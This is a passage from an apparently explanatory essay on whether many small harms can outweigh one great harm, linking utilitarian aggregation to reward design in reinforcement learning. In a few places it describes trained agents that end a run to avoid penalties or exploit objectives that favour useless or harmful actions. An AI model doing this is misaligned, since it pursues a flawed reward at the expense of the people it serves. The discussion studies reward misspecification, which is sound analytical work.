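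The chain of harms must reach death in a finite number of steps. Even if enough instances of each harm can outweigh a slightly worse one, the steps could shrink, like the terms of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, and never reach death. Norcross partly addresses this problem by naming the injuries in the chain. In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) nevertheless argues that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption.

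Anyone who rejects the conclusion but accepts transitivity has to find a step at which Replacement fails. One candidate is death, since it takes away everything a person has, but Norcross replies that one person's death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

A critic could instead place the break at some level of pain, so that ten minutes at that level is worse than any number of ten-minute pains that are slightly milder. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a second chain, which changes duration rather than intensity. Shortening the original pain by a second while inflicting it on 100,000 times as many people seems to make things worse. After 599 such steps, each person suffers for one second. Replacing each one-second pain with ten minutes of the slightly milder pain also seems to make things worse. If every step does, then some number of the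 milder pains is worse than the original. To keep the break, the critic has to say that at least one of these changes makes things no worse, such as taking one second off a pain and multiplying its victims by 100,000.

Several critics thought such breaks are common in nature. One commenter pointed out that a trillion low-frequency radio waves can't knock an electron loose, though a single gamma ray can, and that the nerve fibres that carry a light touch differ from those that carry agony. Avi Parrack, whom Bentham's Bulldog answers in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2026), described adding water to a thimble while warming it by tiny amounts. The amount of water grows at every step for a long time, and then it all evaporates.

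Examples like these show that pain might rise sharply at some point, but a sharp rise only makes one step of the chain larger, so more people are needed to make up for it. The chain breaks only if the pains above the rise are so bad that no number of pains below it could match them, and facts about nerves can't establish that. Another critic proposed that the chain breaks where a pain becomes unbearable. Bentham's Bulldog replies that whether someone can bear a pain may depend on something as trivial as the colour of the light in the room.

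### Giving up transitivity

A few philosophers reject the second premise. Larry Temkin, building on an example by Stuart Rachels, compares a series of very long lives that are all worth living. The first contains two years of excruciating torture. In each later life, the pain is a little milder but lasts twice as long. By the 25th life, the pain is that of a hangnail and lasts more than 32 million years. Each life seems worse than the one before it, yet most people would choose the hangnail over the torture. Temkin concludes that "better than" isn't always transitive.

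Norcross doubts that anyone can judge the last comparison. Two years out of 32 million is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes out of an 80-year life, and few people can imagine having a hangnail for even a few years without a break. He also describes a choice in which "better than" is not transitive. A trolley with three cars is approaching a fork, and its driver can send all three cars down any one track. The left track leads to one death, the middle one to a million broken legs and the right one to ten billion mild headaches. If he does nothing, one car goes down each track and all three harms occur. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whichever track the driver picks, another would have been better.

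Bentham's Bulldog adds that cyclic preferences can cost money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny to trade B for A, another to trade A for C, and a third to trade C for B. She then has what she started with, minus three cents. Some decision rules avoid this loss, but they make a person's choice between two things depend on earlier or later trades.

### The risk argument

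Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose that five million people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of dying. About five of them will die, and the chance that nobody dies is below 1%. It would be better for just one person to die than for all five million to run this risk. Running the risk would in turn be better than each of them having a moderate headache for 24 hours, at least if people are right to accept such risks to avoid such headaches, as they do when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. So one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

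This argument needs no chain of tiny steps, and it produces a number that a large city or a taxi fleet could reach. Its main premise is that whatever gives each person better prospects is better overall. This is close to a premise of the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utilities. Elliott Thornley made the same point in the 2026 exchange. He argued that if every member of an enormous population would rather face a tiny enough risk of torture than the certainty of a speck of dust, they would all be better off with the risk.

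Bentham's Bulldog uses a version from the philosopher Michael Huemer, which assumes instead that what happens in distant places doesn't affect which of two options is better here. Let *R* be an unimaginably large number, and suppose that sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe is better than a 1-in-*R* chance of sparing one person torture. If *R* planets face the same choice, and nothing on one planet affects another, sparing the toes is better on each planet and so better overall. But taking the 1-in-*R* chance on every planet would spare one person from torture on average. Enough stubbed toes are therefore worse than about one torture.

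A critic can deny the starting point by holding that any risk of torture is worse than a speck. Ibrahim Dagher, who took part in the exchange, would prefer a certain but slightly worse speck to an ordinary speck with a minuscule chance of torture. Bentham's Bulldog objects that, on this view, it would be a mistake to scratch an itchy nose if doing so raised the chance of torture by one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros).

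The premise about prospects is easier to resist. Once someone has died so that others could avoid headaches, it may not be enough, from her point of view, that the odds were acceptable to her beforehand. Scanlon faced a similar problem. A company that builds enough transmitters can be almost certain that some technician will be hurt as badly as Jones, yet building them seems permissible. Scanlon answers that the company may build them if it takes reasonable precautions, but that it must still rescue Jones once he is trapped.

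Norcross thinks most people already accept trades between lives and convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States, and the main drawback would be slower journeys, but few people believe the government is obliged to introduce one. He finds no moral difference that would justify tolerating those deaths but condemning the choice to let someone die to cure headaches.

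Nobody can tell which road victims would have lived under a lower speed limit, but that doesn't excuse the higher one, since a governor who bombs a ruined city to kill its last survivors is no better for not knowing their names. Drivers choose to take the risk, but children in the back seat don't, and neither do the people who die from the extra pollution. The fact that a high speed limit only lets people die doesn't justify it either. In another of Norcross's cases, Fred is carrying a headache cure to a neighbouring town when he passes a baby drowning in a pond. If he stops to help, he will miss his train. Leaving the baby to drown seems as bad as killing someone to cure the headaches, although Fred would kill nobody and intend nobody's death.

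Carlson calls the comparison with speed limits dubious. Some readers have drawn the opposite lesson, that the limit should be 50. Norcross replies that the same reasoning would support 40, 30, or a ban on private cars.

### The separateness of persons

In the transmitter case, no viewer loses more than fifteen minutes of football, while Jones would spend up to an hour in agony. Scanlon compares the complaints of individuals one at a time, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's. John Taurek had taken this idea further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He argued that a thousand people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anybody, because nobody feels all of them. He applied the same reasoning to deaths and proposed tossing a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or five.

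In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) also summarises Taurek's argument about unequal harms. In this case, we can save either X's life or Y's arm. If the choice were Y's, he would be permitted to save his own arm. Taurek argues that our obligations must be the same as Y's, so it can't be true that we ought to save X's life. Parfit replies that people may give special weight to their own interests, but a stranger choosing between X and Y has no such excuse for saving the arm.

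Few philosophers follow Taurek in tossing a coin to choose between saving one person and saving five. If five deaths are worse than one, then harms to different people can add up to something worse even though nobody experiences the total. Li (2006), in *Can Many Headaches Morally Outweigh a Human Life?*, disputes the narrower assumption that even trivial harms to different people can be added together.

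Temkin's hangnail raises another problem for this objection. In his example, one person feels all the pain, yet most people still think that no amount of hangnail pain could be as bad as the torture. If the separateness of persons explained the resistance to adding harms, that resistance should disappear when there is only one person. Some of it may, since people often accept a long nuisance to avoid a short, sharp pain. But enough resistance remains to suggest that people are also reacting to the difference in severity.

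### Harms that differ in kind

Perhaps death and torture are worse than any number of headaches. Philosophers call such an ordering *lexical* because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Dorsey (2009) defends a view of this type in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, arguing from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches could outweigh the loss of a good life.

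Norcross uses torture to test whether many minor harms can outweigh a great one. A very long and happy life that includes two years of torture could still be worth living. He describes another life with no torture but with tasteless food, bad relationships, a tedious job, a draughty one-room flat, a lumpy bed and a permanent hangnail. If that life isn't worth living, it is worse than the one with torture, so enough minor troubles can outweigh torture. He admits this doesn't show that hangnails alone could outweigh torture, but it undermines the claim that only suffering of the same kind can.

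In practice, the lower level of a lexical ordering has no effect on decisions. Almost every action slightly changes the chance of somebody's death, and that change decides the matter before headaches are considered. Yudkowsky borrows an illustration from Peter Norvig, the co-author of the textbook with the step-penalty grid. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must never harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, and that law takes strict priority over their other two. Since there would always be some slight risk to a human, the other two laws would never affect what a robot did.

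A defender of a lexical view could ignore risks below some level, such as one in a billion. But a thousand risks of one in two billion add up to one in two million, so the defender would also have to explain why the risks can be ignored separately but not together.

### Harms with a ceiling

Dagher's own view, which he calls *bounded aggregation*, is that each additional harm of the same type adds less than the one before. If the first speck has a badness of 1, the second ½ and the third ¼, the total never reaches 2, no matter how many eyes get a speck. A torture with a badness of 3 would therefore be worse than any number of specks.

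Ceilings on the total badness of each level of pain also allow one to reject the spectrum argument without claiming that one pain is worse than any number of slightly milder ones. Suppose a single torture has a badness of 50 and any number of tortures together stay below 100. The ceiling is 99 for slightly milder pains, 98 for the next level, and so on down to 1 for specks. Enough of the slightly milder pains can be worse than one torture, since their total can rise above 50. The same is true at each of the next levels until the ceiling reaches 50, where no number of pains can match a total above 50 from the level above. The milder pains fall short only when many people suffer the worse pain, because a single pain can always be outweighed by enough pains of the next level down.

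Norcross had noticed this consequence in a model of Temkin's, in which two years of torture score 7 for badness and a hangnail can never score more than 1. If every life in the series is worse than the one before, every score after the first must be above 7, including the hangnail's, which contradicts its limit of 1. Temkin could accept limits on badness scores or the claim that every step makes things worse, but not both.

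Bentham's Bulldog has two further objections to putting a ceiling on the total badness of a kind of harm. If torture has a ceiling and enough people are already being tortured somewhere in the universe, torturing a million more makes things almost no worse. And if the badness of a headache depends on how many other people have headaches, a person would have to know about headaches in distant galaxies to know how bad her own is. Yudkowsky's case for adding up harms starts from the opposite premise, that saving a life is worth the same however many people are alive on the other side of the planet.

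A defender could apply ceilings only to minor harms, which would at least avoid the result about torture. But how much a headache counts would still depend on distant headaches. Dagher gives the additive view a probability of about 0.4 and finds the risk argument the most worrying objection to his own view.

### Partial aggregation

Many philosophers think the number of people harmed should count when the harms are similar, but not when one harm is far worse. In an example from Frances Kamm, a doctor can save only one of two dying people, and saving the second would also cure a third person's sore throat. Adding up the benefits would favour saving the second. Kamm thinks the sore throat is irrelevant to the choice of whose life to save.

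Alex Voorhoeve turned this thought into a rule in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Everyone an agent could help has a claim, which is stronger the more the person stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. The agent should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims. On this view, called *partial aggregation*, small harms add up against a larger one only if each is serious enough compared with it.

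Voorhoeve decides whether a claim is relevant by asking whether a person could permissibly avoid that harm herself instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. A lost leg is relevant to a death because someone may be allowed to save her own leg instead of a stranger's life, but a headache isn't, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

Suppose that a claim to avoid death has strength 1,000, a claim to avoid losing a leg 200, and a claim to avoid a broken leg 20, and that a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing one. Six lost legs then outweigh one death, by 1,200 to 1,000, and sixty-one broken legs outweigh six lost legs, by 1,220 to 1,200. But no number of broken legs outweighs a death, because 20 is less than a tenth of 1,000, so the pairwise choices form a cycle.

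Voorhoeve can reply that his rule concerns what people ought to do rather than which outcome is better, and that a claim's relevance should depend on the options. But his rule still has an odd result. It tells a rescuer who can save either six people from losing a leg or 61 from breaking one to save the 61. If she gains a third option, saving one person's life, the broken legs become irrelevant and she should save the six.

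Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) argues that partial aggregation has unacceptable results when the people in a group have claims of different strengths. With the numbers above, eleven broken legs outweigh one lost leg, by 220 to 200. If one dying person is added to each group, the broken legs become irrelevant because they are too minor compared with a life, but the lost leg remains relevant. The rescuer should then switch to the other group, even though the same claim was added to both.

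Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) argues that no version of the view handles risk adequately. One version multiplies the strength of each claim by its probability. If a claim against death has a strength of 1,000 and a claim against a headache has a strength of 1, a one-in-a-million risk of death has a strength of 0.001, which is too weak to count against the headache. The rule would then spare one person a headache even if a billion people each had to run that risk and about a thousand of them would die. Another version gives a full-strength claim to whoever is actually going to die. Headaches would then never count against even a tiny risk of death, and the rule would forbid gambles that everyone involved wants to take.

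Repeated choices cause similar trouble. Suppose each of 500,000 people will at some point be about to lose a leg, and each time a rescuer can either save that person's leg or spare all the others an hour's headache. Under the rule, the headaches are irrelevant, so she saves the leg every time. At the end everyone has both legs but has had a headache for 499,999 hours, or 57 years. Many people would rather lose a leg. If that would indeed be better, following the rule each time has left everybody worse off than always sparing the headaches would have.

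She could avoid this by treating the series as a single decision, in which each person's complaint is 57 years of pain rather than an hour. But then the answer depends on where a series begins and ends, which the rule doesn't specify. Someone setting a taxi's braking policy faces the same question, since the policy could count as one choice or a million separate ones.

### Harms too small to notice

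Some people treat the harm of a dust speck as zero, so that any number of specks still adds up to zero. A thought experiment in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) counts against this. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victim ends the day in severe pain. The torturers then change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

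It would be absurd if the new method made the torture permissible. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people, even if none of them could notice those effects, and that it can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. A rule that ignored every unnoticeable harm would permit each button press and so the whole day's agony.

The example doesn't show that 3^^^3 specks are worse than a torture. The small increases in each victim's pain add up to severe pain for that victim, whereas each speck is in a different person's eye. Scanlon could condemn the torturers without adding anything up across people, since every victim has a serious complaint about what the torturers do together.

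Warren Quinn's self-torturer is a similar case with one person. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and gets $10,000 each time he moves up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always moves up. At the top he has $10 million but is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to zero.

Norcross replies that the man makes the wrong comparison. If he compared each setting with zero instead of with the previous one, he would at some setting stop saying that the two felt the same. Something must have changed at that step, even if he couldn't feel it when he moved up. A designer can make the same mistake by approving each small increase in harshness because it is no worse than the last version.

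### How far to trust these judgements

Defenders of adding up harms argue that people resist it because they are bad at responding to quantity. In one study that Yudkowsky mentions, people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In another, they gave far more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight that included that child, although the sum needed was the same. If people's intuitions barely change between one child and eight, their feeling that 3^^^3 specks are a small matter is poor evidence that it is true.

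Doubts about intuitions involving large numbers also apply to the argument on the other side. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees seem obviously worse off together than one person at 200, but it is less obvious that Replacement still holds when the number of people has 17,000 digits. On views with a ceiling, it fails exactly when the numbers are large. Someone who distrusts these intuitions has to defend those steps with a principle instead, such as the claim that distant suffering doesn't change how bad a headache is.

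Bentham's Bulldog thinks intuitions about principles deserve more trust than intuitions about cases. If people judge cases correctly 90% of the time, a true principle that covers 100 cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so one apparent counterexample is weak evidence against it. But a principle that is false in three of those cases would seem wrong in about 12, which makes it hard to distinguish from a true one. Agreement with most cases is therefore weak evidence that a principle holds in the extreme ones.

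The thought experiments also leave out much of what makes real minor harms matter. Yudkowsky had to stipulate that the dust specks caused no accidents, and readers kept raising accidents anyway. Excluding such effects lets a philosopher isolate the question of whether small harms add up at all. But the harm from real specks in drivers' eyes depends on how often they lead to crashes, which can be learned only from data.

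Even if the arguments for adding succeed, they don't establish how many small harms equal a great one. The spectrum argument shows at most that some finite number is enough, and that number could be ten billion or have 18,000 digits. A designer can't just choose an enormous number to be safe. If an injury counted as much as 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ jolts, any measurable increase in the risk of injury would outweigh all the jolts the fleet could ever cause, so counting jolts wouldn't change how the cars drove. A usable number has to come from the risks that people would accept to avoid a jolt, as in Norcross's comparison of headaches with a one-in-a-million chance of death.

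## Where utilitarian accounting and reward design match and where they differ

Utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up how well each person fares in it. If *u*₁ is the first person's well-being, *w*₁ is the weight it gets and there are *N* people, the total is

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*_N *u*_N.

A discounted return has the same form, with time steps in place of people. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that a reinforcement learning agent also follows the logic of hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least pain. On her account, the agent uses rewards and penalties to tell which actions to choose and which to avoid, as a utilitarian uses pleasure and pain.

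| Utilitarian total | Return |
|---|---|
| People | Time steps |
| Harm to a person | Penalty at a step |
| Weight given to each person | Coefficient given to each term |
| Population size | Length of the run |

The third row is only a loose match. In the taxi company's sum, the coefficient of 0.01 applies to jolts as a kind of harm, whoever suffers them. The discount factor γ is closer to a weight on a person, because it multiplies everything that happens at a step. If γ is 0.99 per day, a passenger who rides 69 days from now has half the weight of one who rides today. A utilitarian who counts everybody equally would set γ to 1.

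Leaving a person out of a utilitarian total is like leaving a harm out of an AI system's return. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that the attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model could each represent a different person's well-being. If the optimisation converges, anyone the proxy omits ends up as badly off as the model allows.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up well-being comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with very little mathematics. The first four premises are the axioms of expected utility theory. They concern prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities:

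1. Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: as in the spectrum argument, the ranking carries over from one comparison to the next, so it can't run in a circle.
3. Independence: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which of them is better.
4. Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.

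Each person's ranking of prospects and the moral ranking must all satisfy these axioms. A fifth premise, Ex-Ante Pareto, connects the individual rankings to the moral one. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Suppose Ann would benefit from a smoother taxi ride and Bob from a shorter one, and compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both of them their benefit and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives Ann her benefit and tails gives Bob his. Each passenger has a 50% chance either way, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good. If *V* stands for moral value, and giving them nothing has a value of zero, then

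½*V*(both) = ½*V*(Ann only) + ½*V*(Bob only).

Doubling each side of the equation shows that the value of benefiting both people is the sum of the separate values. When only Ann can benefit, the moral ranking has to agree with hers, so *V*(Ann only) is her utility multiplied by a fixed weight. The same is true of Bob, so the value of benefiting both is a weighted sum of their utilities.

Ibrahim Dagher's ceilings on minor harms fail this test. Suppose the first speck of dust has a badness of 1 and the second adds only 0.5. A coin toss that gives two people a speck each or gives neither of them one has an expected badness of 0.75. A toss that decides which one of them gets a speck has an expected badness of 1. Dagher would have to call the first toss better, although each person has the same chance of getting a speck in both.

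Harsanyi's premises don't determine the weights. As Karni and Weymark note, the strong form of the Pareto condition allows every weight to be positive, so the sum can include everyone. But the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that different people's utilities can't be added without a common unit, although they don't need a common zero. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* includes impartiality among the premises, so that everyone's welfare counts alike. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also report what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the utility numbers describe how a person's prospects compare with one another and may not measure how well off that person is.

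### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true. It starts with preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and assumes that these preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory.

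Those axioms give every history a utility, but they don't break it into a convenient sum. A designer could call the change in utility at each step its reward, but that reward might depend on everything that had happened before, and the agent would need a perfect memory to calculate it. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and his co-authors add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let *t* be a step and let *A* and *B* be two possible continuations. Putting *t* in front of both must multiply the difference between their utilities by γ(*t*), a number between 0 and 1:

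*u*(*t* then *A*) − *u*(*t* then *B*) = γ(*t*)[*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)].

If *B* is an empty history with a utility of zero, this becomes

*u*(*t* then *A*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*A*),

where *r*(*t*) is the utility of the step *t* alone. Repeating the calculation for the first step of *A*, then the next, produces a discounted return. The researchers also prove the converse, that every return of this form satisfies all five axioms.

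An objective that exempts the first five jolts of each trip breaks the fifth axiom. A drive *A* with five jolts and a drive *B* with none both score zero. If one more jolt is added to the start of each drive, *A* loses 0.01 points and *B* still loses nothing. No value of γ(*t*) can turn a difference of zero into one of 0.01. The designer can repair this by counting the jolts so far and making the reward depend on the count. Bowling and colleagues allow for such repairs, because a designer may keep track of more than the agent can observe.

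The two theorems share four axioms and differ in the fifth, which separates people in Harsanyi's theorem and time steps in Bowling's. A return can therefore satisfy every axiom of Bowling's theorem without being utilitarian. For example, a designer could make each step's reward depend only on the comfort of the worst-off passenger at that moment.

The reward theorem also fixes the exchange rates, since a given set of preferences determines the rewards except for their scale. However, it assumes the designer already has those preferences, including one between 50,000 jolts and an injury.

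### The axioms that partial aggregation gives up

Defenders of partial aggregation reject different axioms depending on how they apply the view. If Alex Voorhoeve's rule about relevant claims is used to rank outcomes, the cycle among one death, six lost legs and sixty-one broken legs violates Transitivity. Voorhoeve can reply that the rule only governs choices, in which case there is no single ranking for the axioms to describe.

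When outcomes are uncertain, the version that gives a full-strength claim to whoever will actually die forbids some gambles that everyone involved wants to take, so its defenders have to reject Ex-Ante Pareto. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list Voorhoeve himself among the critics who reject that principle for uncertain prospects but could still accept it for certain outcomes.

The version that multiplies each claim by its probability conflicts with Independence instead. Suppose a lottery will kill exactly one of a million people unless somebody else accepts a headache. Each person's one-in-a-million claim is too weak to be relevant, so this version favours holding the lottery. But every possible outcome of the lottery includes a death, which is worse than the headache, and Independence implies that a lottery is worse than the headache if all its outcomes are.

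People who hold that no number of headaches could outweigh a death usually also reject Continuity, which implies that some chance of death is small enough to be exactly as bad as a headache. They may think any chance of death is worse.

Engineers also give up axioms when they cap a harm instead of assigning it a penalty. Suppose the taxi company wants the fastest route that averages no more than ten jolts. A fast route with twelve jolts is then worse than a slow one with eight. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the car takes the chosen route or a third route with four jolts. The averages fall to eight and six, both within the cap, so the plan that includes the fast route becomes the better one. This reversal violates Independence. Bowling and colleagues show that such caps can also violate Continuity, because if a route already averages ten jolts, adding even a slight chance of a rougher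 route makes the plan unacceptable.

### Ending the world to end its suffering

The philosopher Karl Popper suggested replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with the least avoidable suffering. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart objected with the case of a ruler whose weapon can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying of natural causes, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and on this view the ruler would have a duty to use it.

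The ruler is in the same position as an agent that is penalized at every step and ends its run to avoid further penalties. Because the weapon is painless, there is no one-off penalty for stopping. Smart adds that the argument would hold even if the killing hurt somewhat, because the toothache and illness ahead of most people would outweigh a brief pain now. Even if everyone's troubles were as slight as a headache, their total would be more than zero, so killing everyone painlessly would still reduce it.

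Smart's remedy is to count happiness as well as suffering, which corresponds to giving the agent positive rewards for continuing. An engineer could also add a large penalty for ending the run, but a negative utilitarian can't add an equivalent penalty without admitting that something other than suffering matters.

Popper had two further principles, tolerance of the tolerant and opposition to tyranny, and the ruler might violate both. Smart replies that these principles need their own justification, such as the long-run misery tyranny causes. That justification doesn't apply if nobody survives to suffer the misery.

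### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1989, Oregon's legislature set up a commission to rank medical treatments for Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state planned to cover more people by paying only for treatments above a cutoff on the list. The commission's first attempt, in 1990, weighed costs against benefits. Hadorn, in *Oregon Priority-Setting Process*, describes the general rule of dividing each treatment's cost by its expected health benefit. If the treatments with the lowest cost per unit of benefit come first, a fixed budget buys the largest possible total benefit.

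According to The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991), treatments for thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked far above treatment for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. Dental caps for exposed tooth pulp ranked about as high as surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can be fatal.

Suppose a headache treatment costs $5 and adds the equivalent of 0.001 years of healthy life, while a treatment for severe lung disease costs $20,000 and adds half a year. The headache treatment ranks higher because it costs $5,000 per healthy year, compared with $40,000 for the lung treatment. The money for one lung patient would treat 4,000 headaches and add four healthy years in total. An agent with limited time makes a similar choice when it collects many small rewards because each is quick to earn.

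Experts disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some blamed technical flaws and poor measurements. If they were right, the commission had made the same kind of mistake as a taxi company that picks a bad penalty. Others thought that better data wouldn't have helped, because people want to prioritize someone whose life is in danger even when spending the money elsewhere would do more good in total.

The commission stopped ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness alone. It sorted treatments into broad categories, such as maternity care, and ranked the categories using public opinion and its own judgement. Within a category, it considered a treatment's effect on health and its effectiveness, and used cost only to break ties. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the revised list had 709 entries and that the legislature had voted enough money for the first 587, which left out surgery for a slipped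 disc at number 588.

A dental treatment could no longer move up the list just because it was cheap, but the budget no longer bought the greatest measured benefit. The federal government refused to approve the plan in August 1992 on different grounds. *Medicaid* (1992), a set of papers from the US health department (HHS), gives discrimination against disabled people as the main reason.

### What a reward doesn't have to measure

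The numbers in a utilitarian total are supposed to measure what matters, but rewards often have another purpose, such as speeding up learning. If a step penalty meant only for that purpose makes an agent crash, the engineer has made a technical mistake. A utilitarian whose total implies that enough headaches justify a death has to defend that conclusion or find an error in the facts.

Engineers can also revise a reward when they dislike the result. If the taxis brake too hard, the company can raise the penalty for a jolt from 0.01 to 0.1 in the next version. A utilitarian can learn that headaches are worse than she thought, but she can't give them less weight just because their total leads to an unwelcome answer. The engineers' ability to revise the reward protects people only if someone notices the problem and can still change the system.

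The sums also cover different things. John Stuart Mill insists in *Utilitarianism* that the standard is the happiness of everyone concerned, not the agent's own. If rewards were an agent's own pleasure, an agent that maximised them would be an egoist. Roff agrees that utilitarianism isn't egoism, but argues that a reward-maximising agent and a utilitarian both pursue a good defined outside themselves. Her comparison works for a taxi whose rewards reflect the welfare of passengers and pedestrians, but less well for a program whose rewards are video game points.

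The objection from the separateness of persons applies to a return only when it combines harms to different people. It applies to a taxi fleet's return, which adds up harms to different passengers, but not to a home robot's return if the penalties all measure delays to its owner.

### Standards and procedures

Utilitarians answer some objections by separating a standard of rightness from a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. By their standard, an act is right if it produces the greatest total well-being. But people may produce more well-being by following a simple rule than by calculating the effects of each act.

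The taxi company could use its objective to compare braking rules and then program the cars to follow the best one. Suppose an extra injury risk of 1 in 100,000 is as bad as a jolt. If the cars' estimates of that risk are often wrong by 1 in 10,000, they can't tell whether the risk at a particular stop is worse than a jolt. A fixed rule could then cause less harm than a new calculation at every stop.

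Roff argues that the distinction tends to collapse. Rule utilitarians say that people should follow the rules whose general observance produces the most utility. When breaking such a rule would clearly do more good, they can either break it, as an act utilitarian would, or keep it and be accused of "rule worship". She thinks it is more coherent to use the standard and the procedure together, as she believes reinforcement learning does.

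Her argument works best against people who think that following the rule makes an act right. Someone who sees the rule as a tool can admit that breaking it would sometimes be right, but deny that drivers or software can recognise those cases reliably. Reinforcement learning can also separate the standard for judging actions from the method for choosing them. Engineers use the return to select a policy during training, and the finished policy may choose actions without calculating any returns.

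This reply doesn't correct a bad exchange rate, because if a standard gives injuries too little weight, the best rule by that standard will allow too many of them. But the reply means that a utilitarian needn't want an AI system to maximise total welfare directly. If a system with strict limits on injuries led to better results, a utilitarian should favour building it.

### Eckersley's argument against fixed utility functions

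Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed number of people, and Harsanyi notes that maximising the total is then equivalent to maximising the average. When a decision affects how many people will exist, the two goals can lead to different choices, as they can for an agent that controls the length of its run.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues from such cases that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have fixed utility functions. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them shows that no complete and transitive ranking of populations can satisfy four conditions:

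1. Quality: some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Dominance Addition: improving everyone's life and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
3. Inequality Aversion: if enough badly off people join a well-off group, giving everyone the same welfare, slightly above that of the badly off, would be at least as good.
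4. Egalitarian Dominance: an equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second.

Suppose a welfare of 100 is very high and a life at 3 or less is barely worth living. In the population that satisfies Quality, everyone is at 100. Dominance Addition implies that raising them to 101 and adding an enormous number of people at 1 is no worse. Inequality Aversion implies that putting everyone in this larger population at 2 is at least as good, and Egalitarian Dominance implies that putting them all at 3 is better still. The last population is therefore better than the first, but Quality implies that the first is at least as good as the last.

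A system that maximises total welfare gives up the Quality condition, and one that maximises average welfare gives up Dominance Addition. Eckersley doesn't think that learning the objective from people would help, because their judgements contain the same conflict. Some philosophers would accept giving up a condition, such as Michael Huemer, who defends the conclusion that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller and very happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any such answer into a system while people disagree so much.

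One proposal is that the system should be uncertain about which outcomes are better. If it assigns probabilities to different rankings, each ranking must break at least one of the four conditions. The probabilities of breaking them therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 25% or more. For a cycle of *m* comparisons, at least one probability is 1/*m* or more. The system could act when one option is likely enough to be better and otherwise ask a person.

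The best reply is that somebody still has to decide, and a person who is asked faces the same four conditions. Doing nothing has consequences too. Eckersley accepts that a system with an uncertain objective will sometimes break a condition, at least through inaction. If the system maximised the probability-weighted average of its possible objectives, it would have a utility function again. The theorem is therefore a problem for anyone who wants a complete ranking of populations, including a committee or a government, and gives no special reason to avoid utility functions. Asking people about contested decisions may still be wise, but mainly because a mistake could be serious and hard to reverse.

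Most systems also don't decide who will exist. However a taxi brakes, it affects almost the same people, and for a fixed population Harsanyi's sum satisfies all his premises without contradiction. Eckersley replies that small decisions involve similar conflicts, and he expects other competing values to produce similar theorems.

The chain from torture to lukewarm discomfort is one example, since its steps conflict with the belief that no amount of discomfort could be worse than torture. But if the chain has 9,000 steps, adding that belief makes a cycle of 9,001 comparisons, and Eckersley's minimum falls to about 0.01%. A system could be 99.98% confident in every comparison and hardly ever ask for help.

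## Experiments with agents trained on small penalties and rewards

The calculations so far have mostly concerned the best policy for an objective, but a trained agent may never find that policy. If the agent does something useless or harmful because the objective favours it, the engineers have to change the penalties or rewards, since more training would only make the agent do it more consistently. If the agent just hasn't learned anything better yet, more training may be enough.

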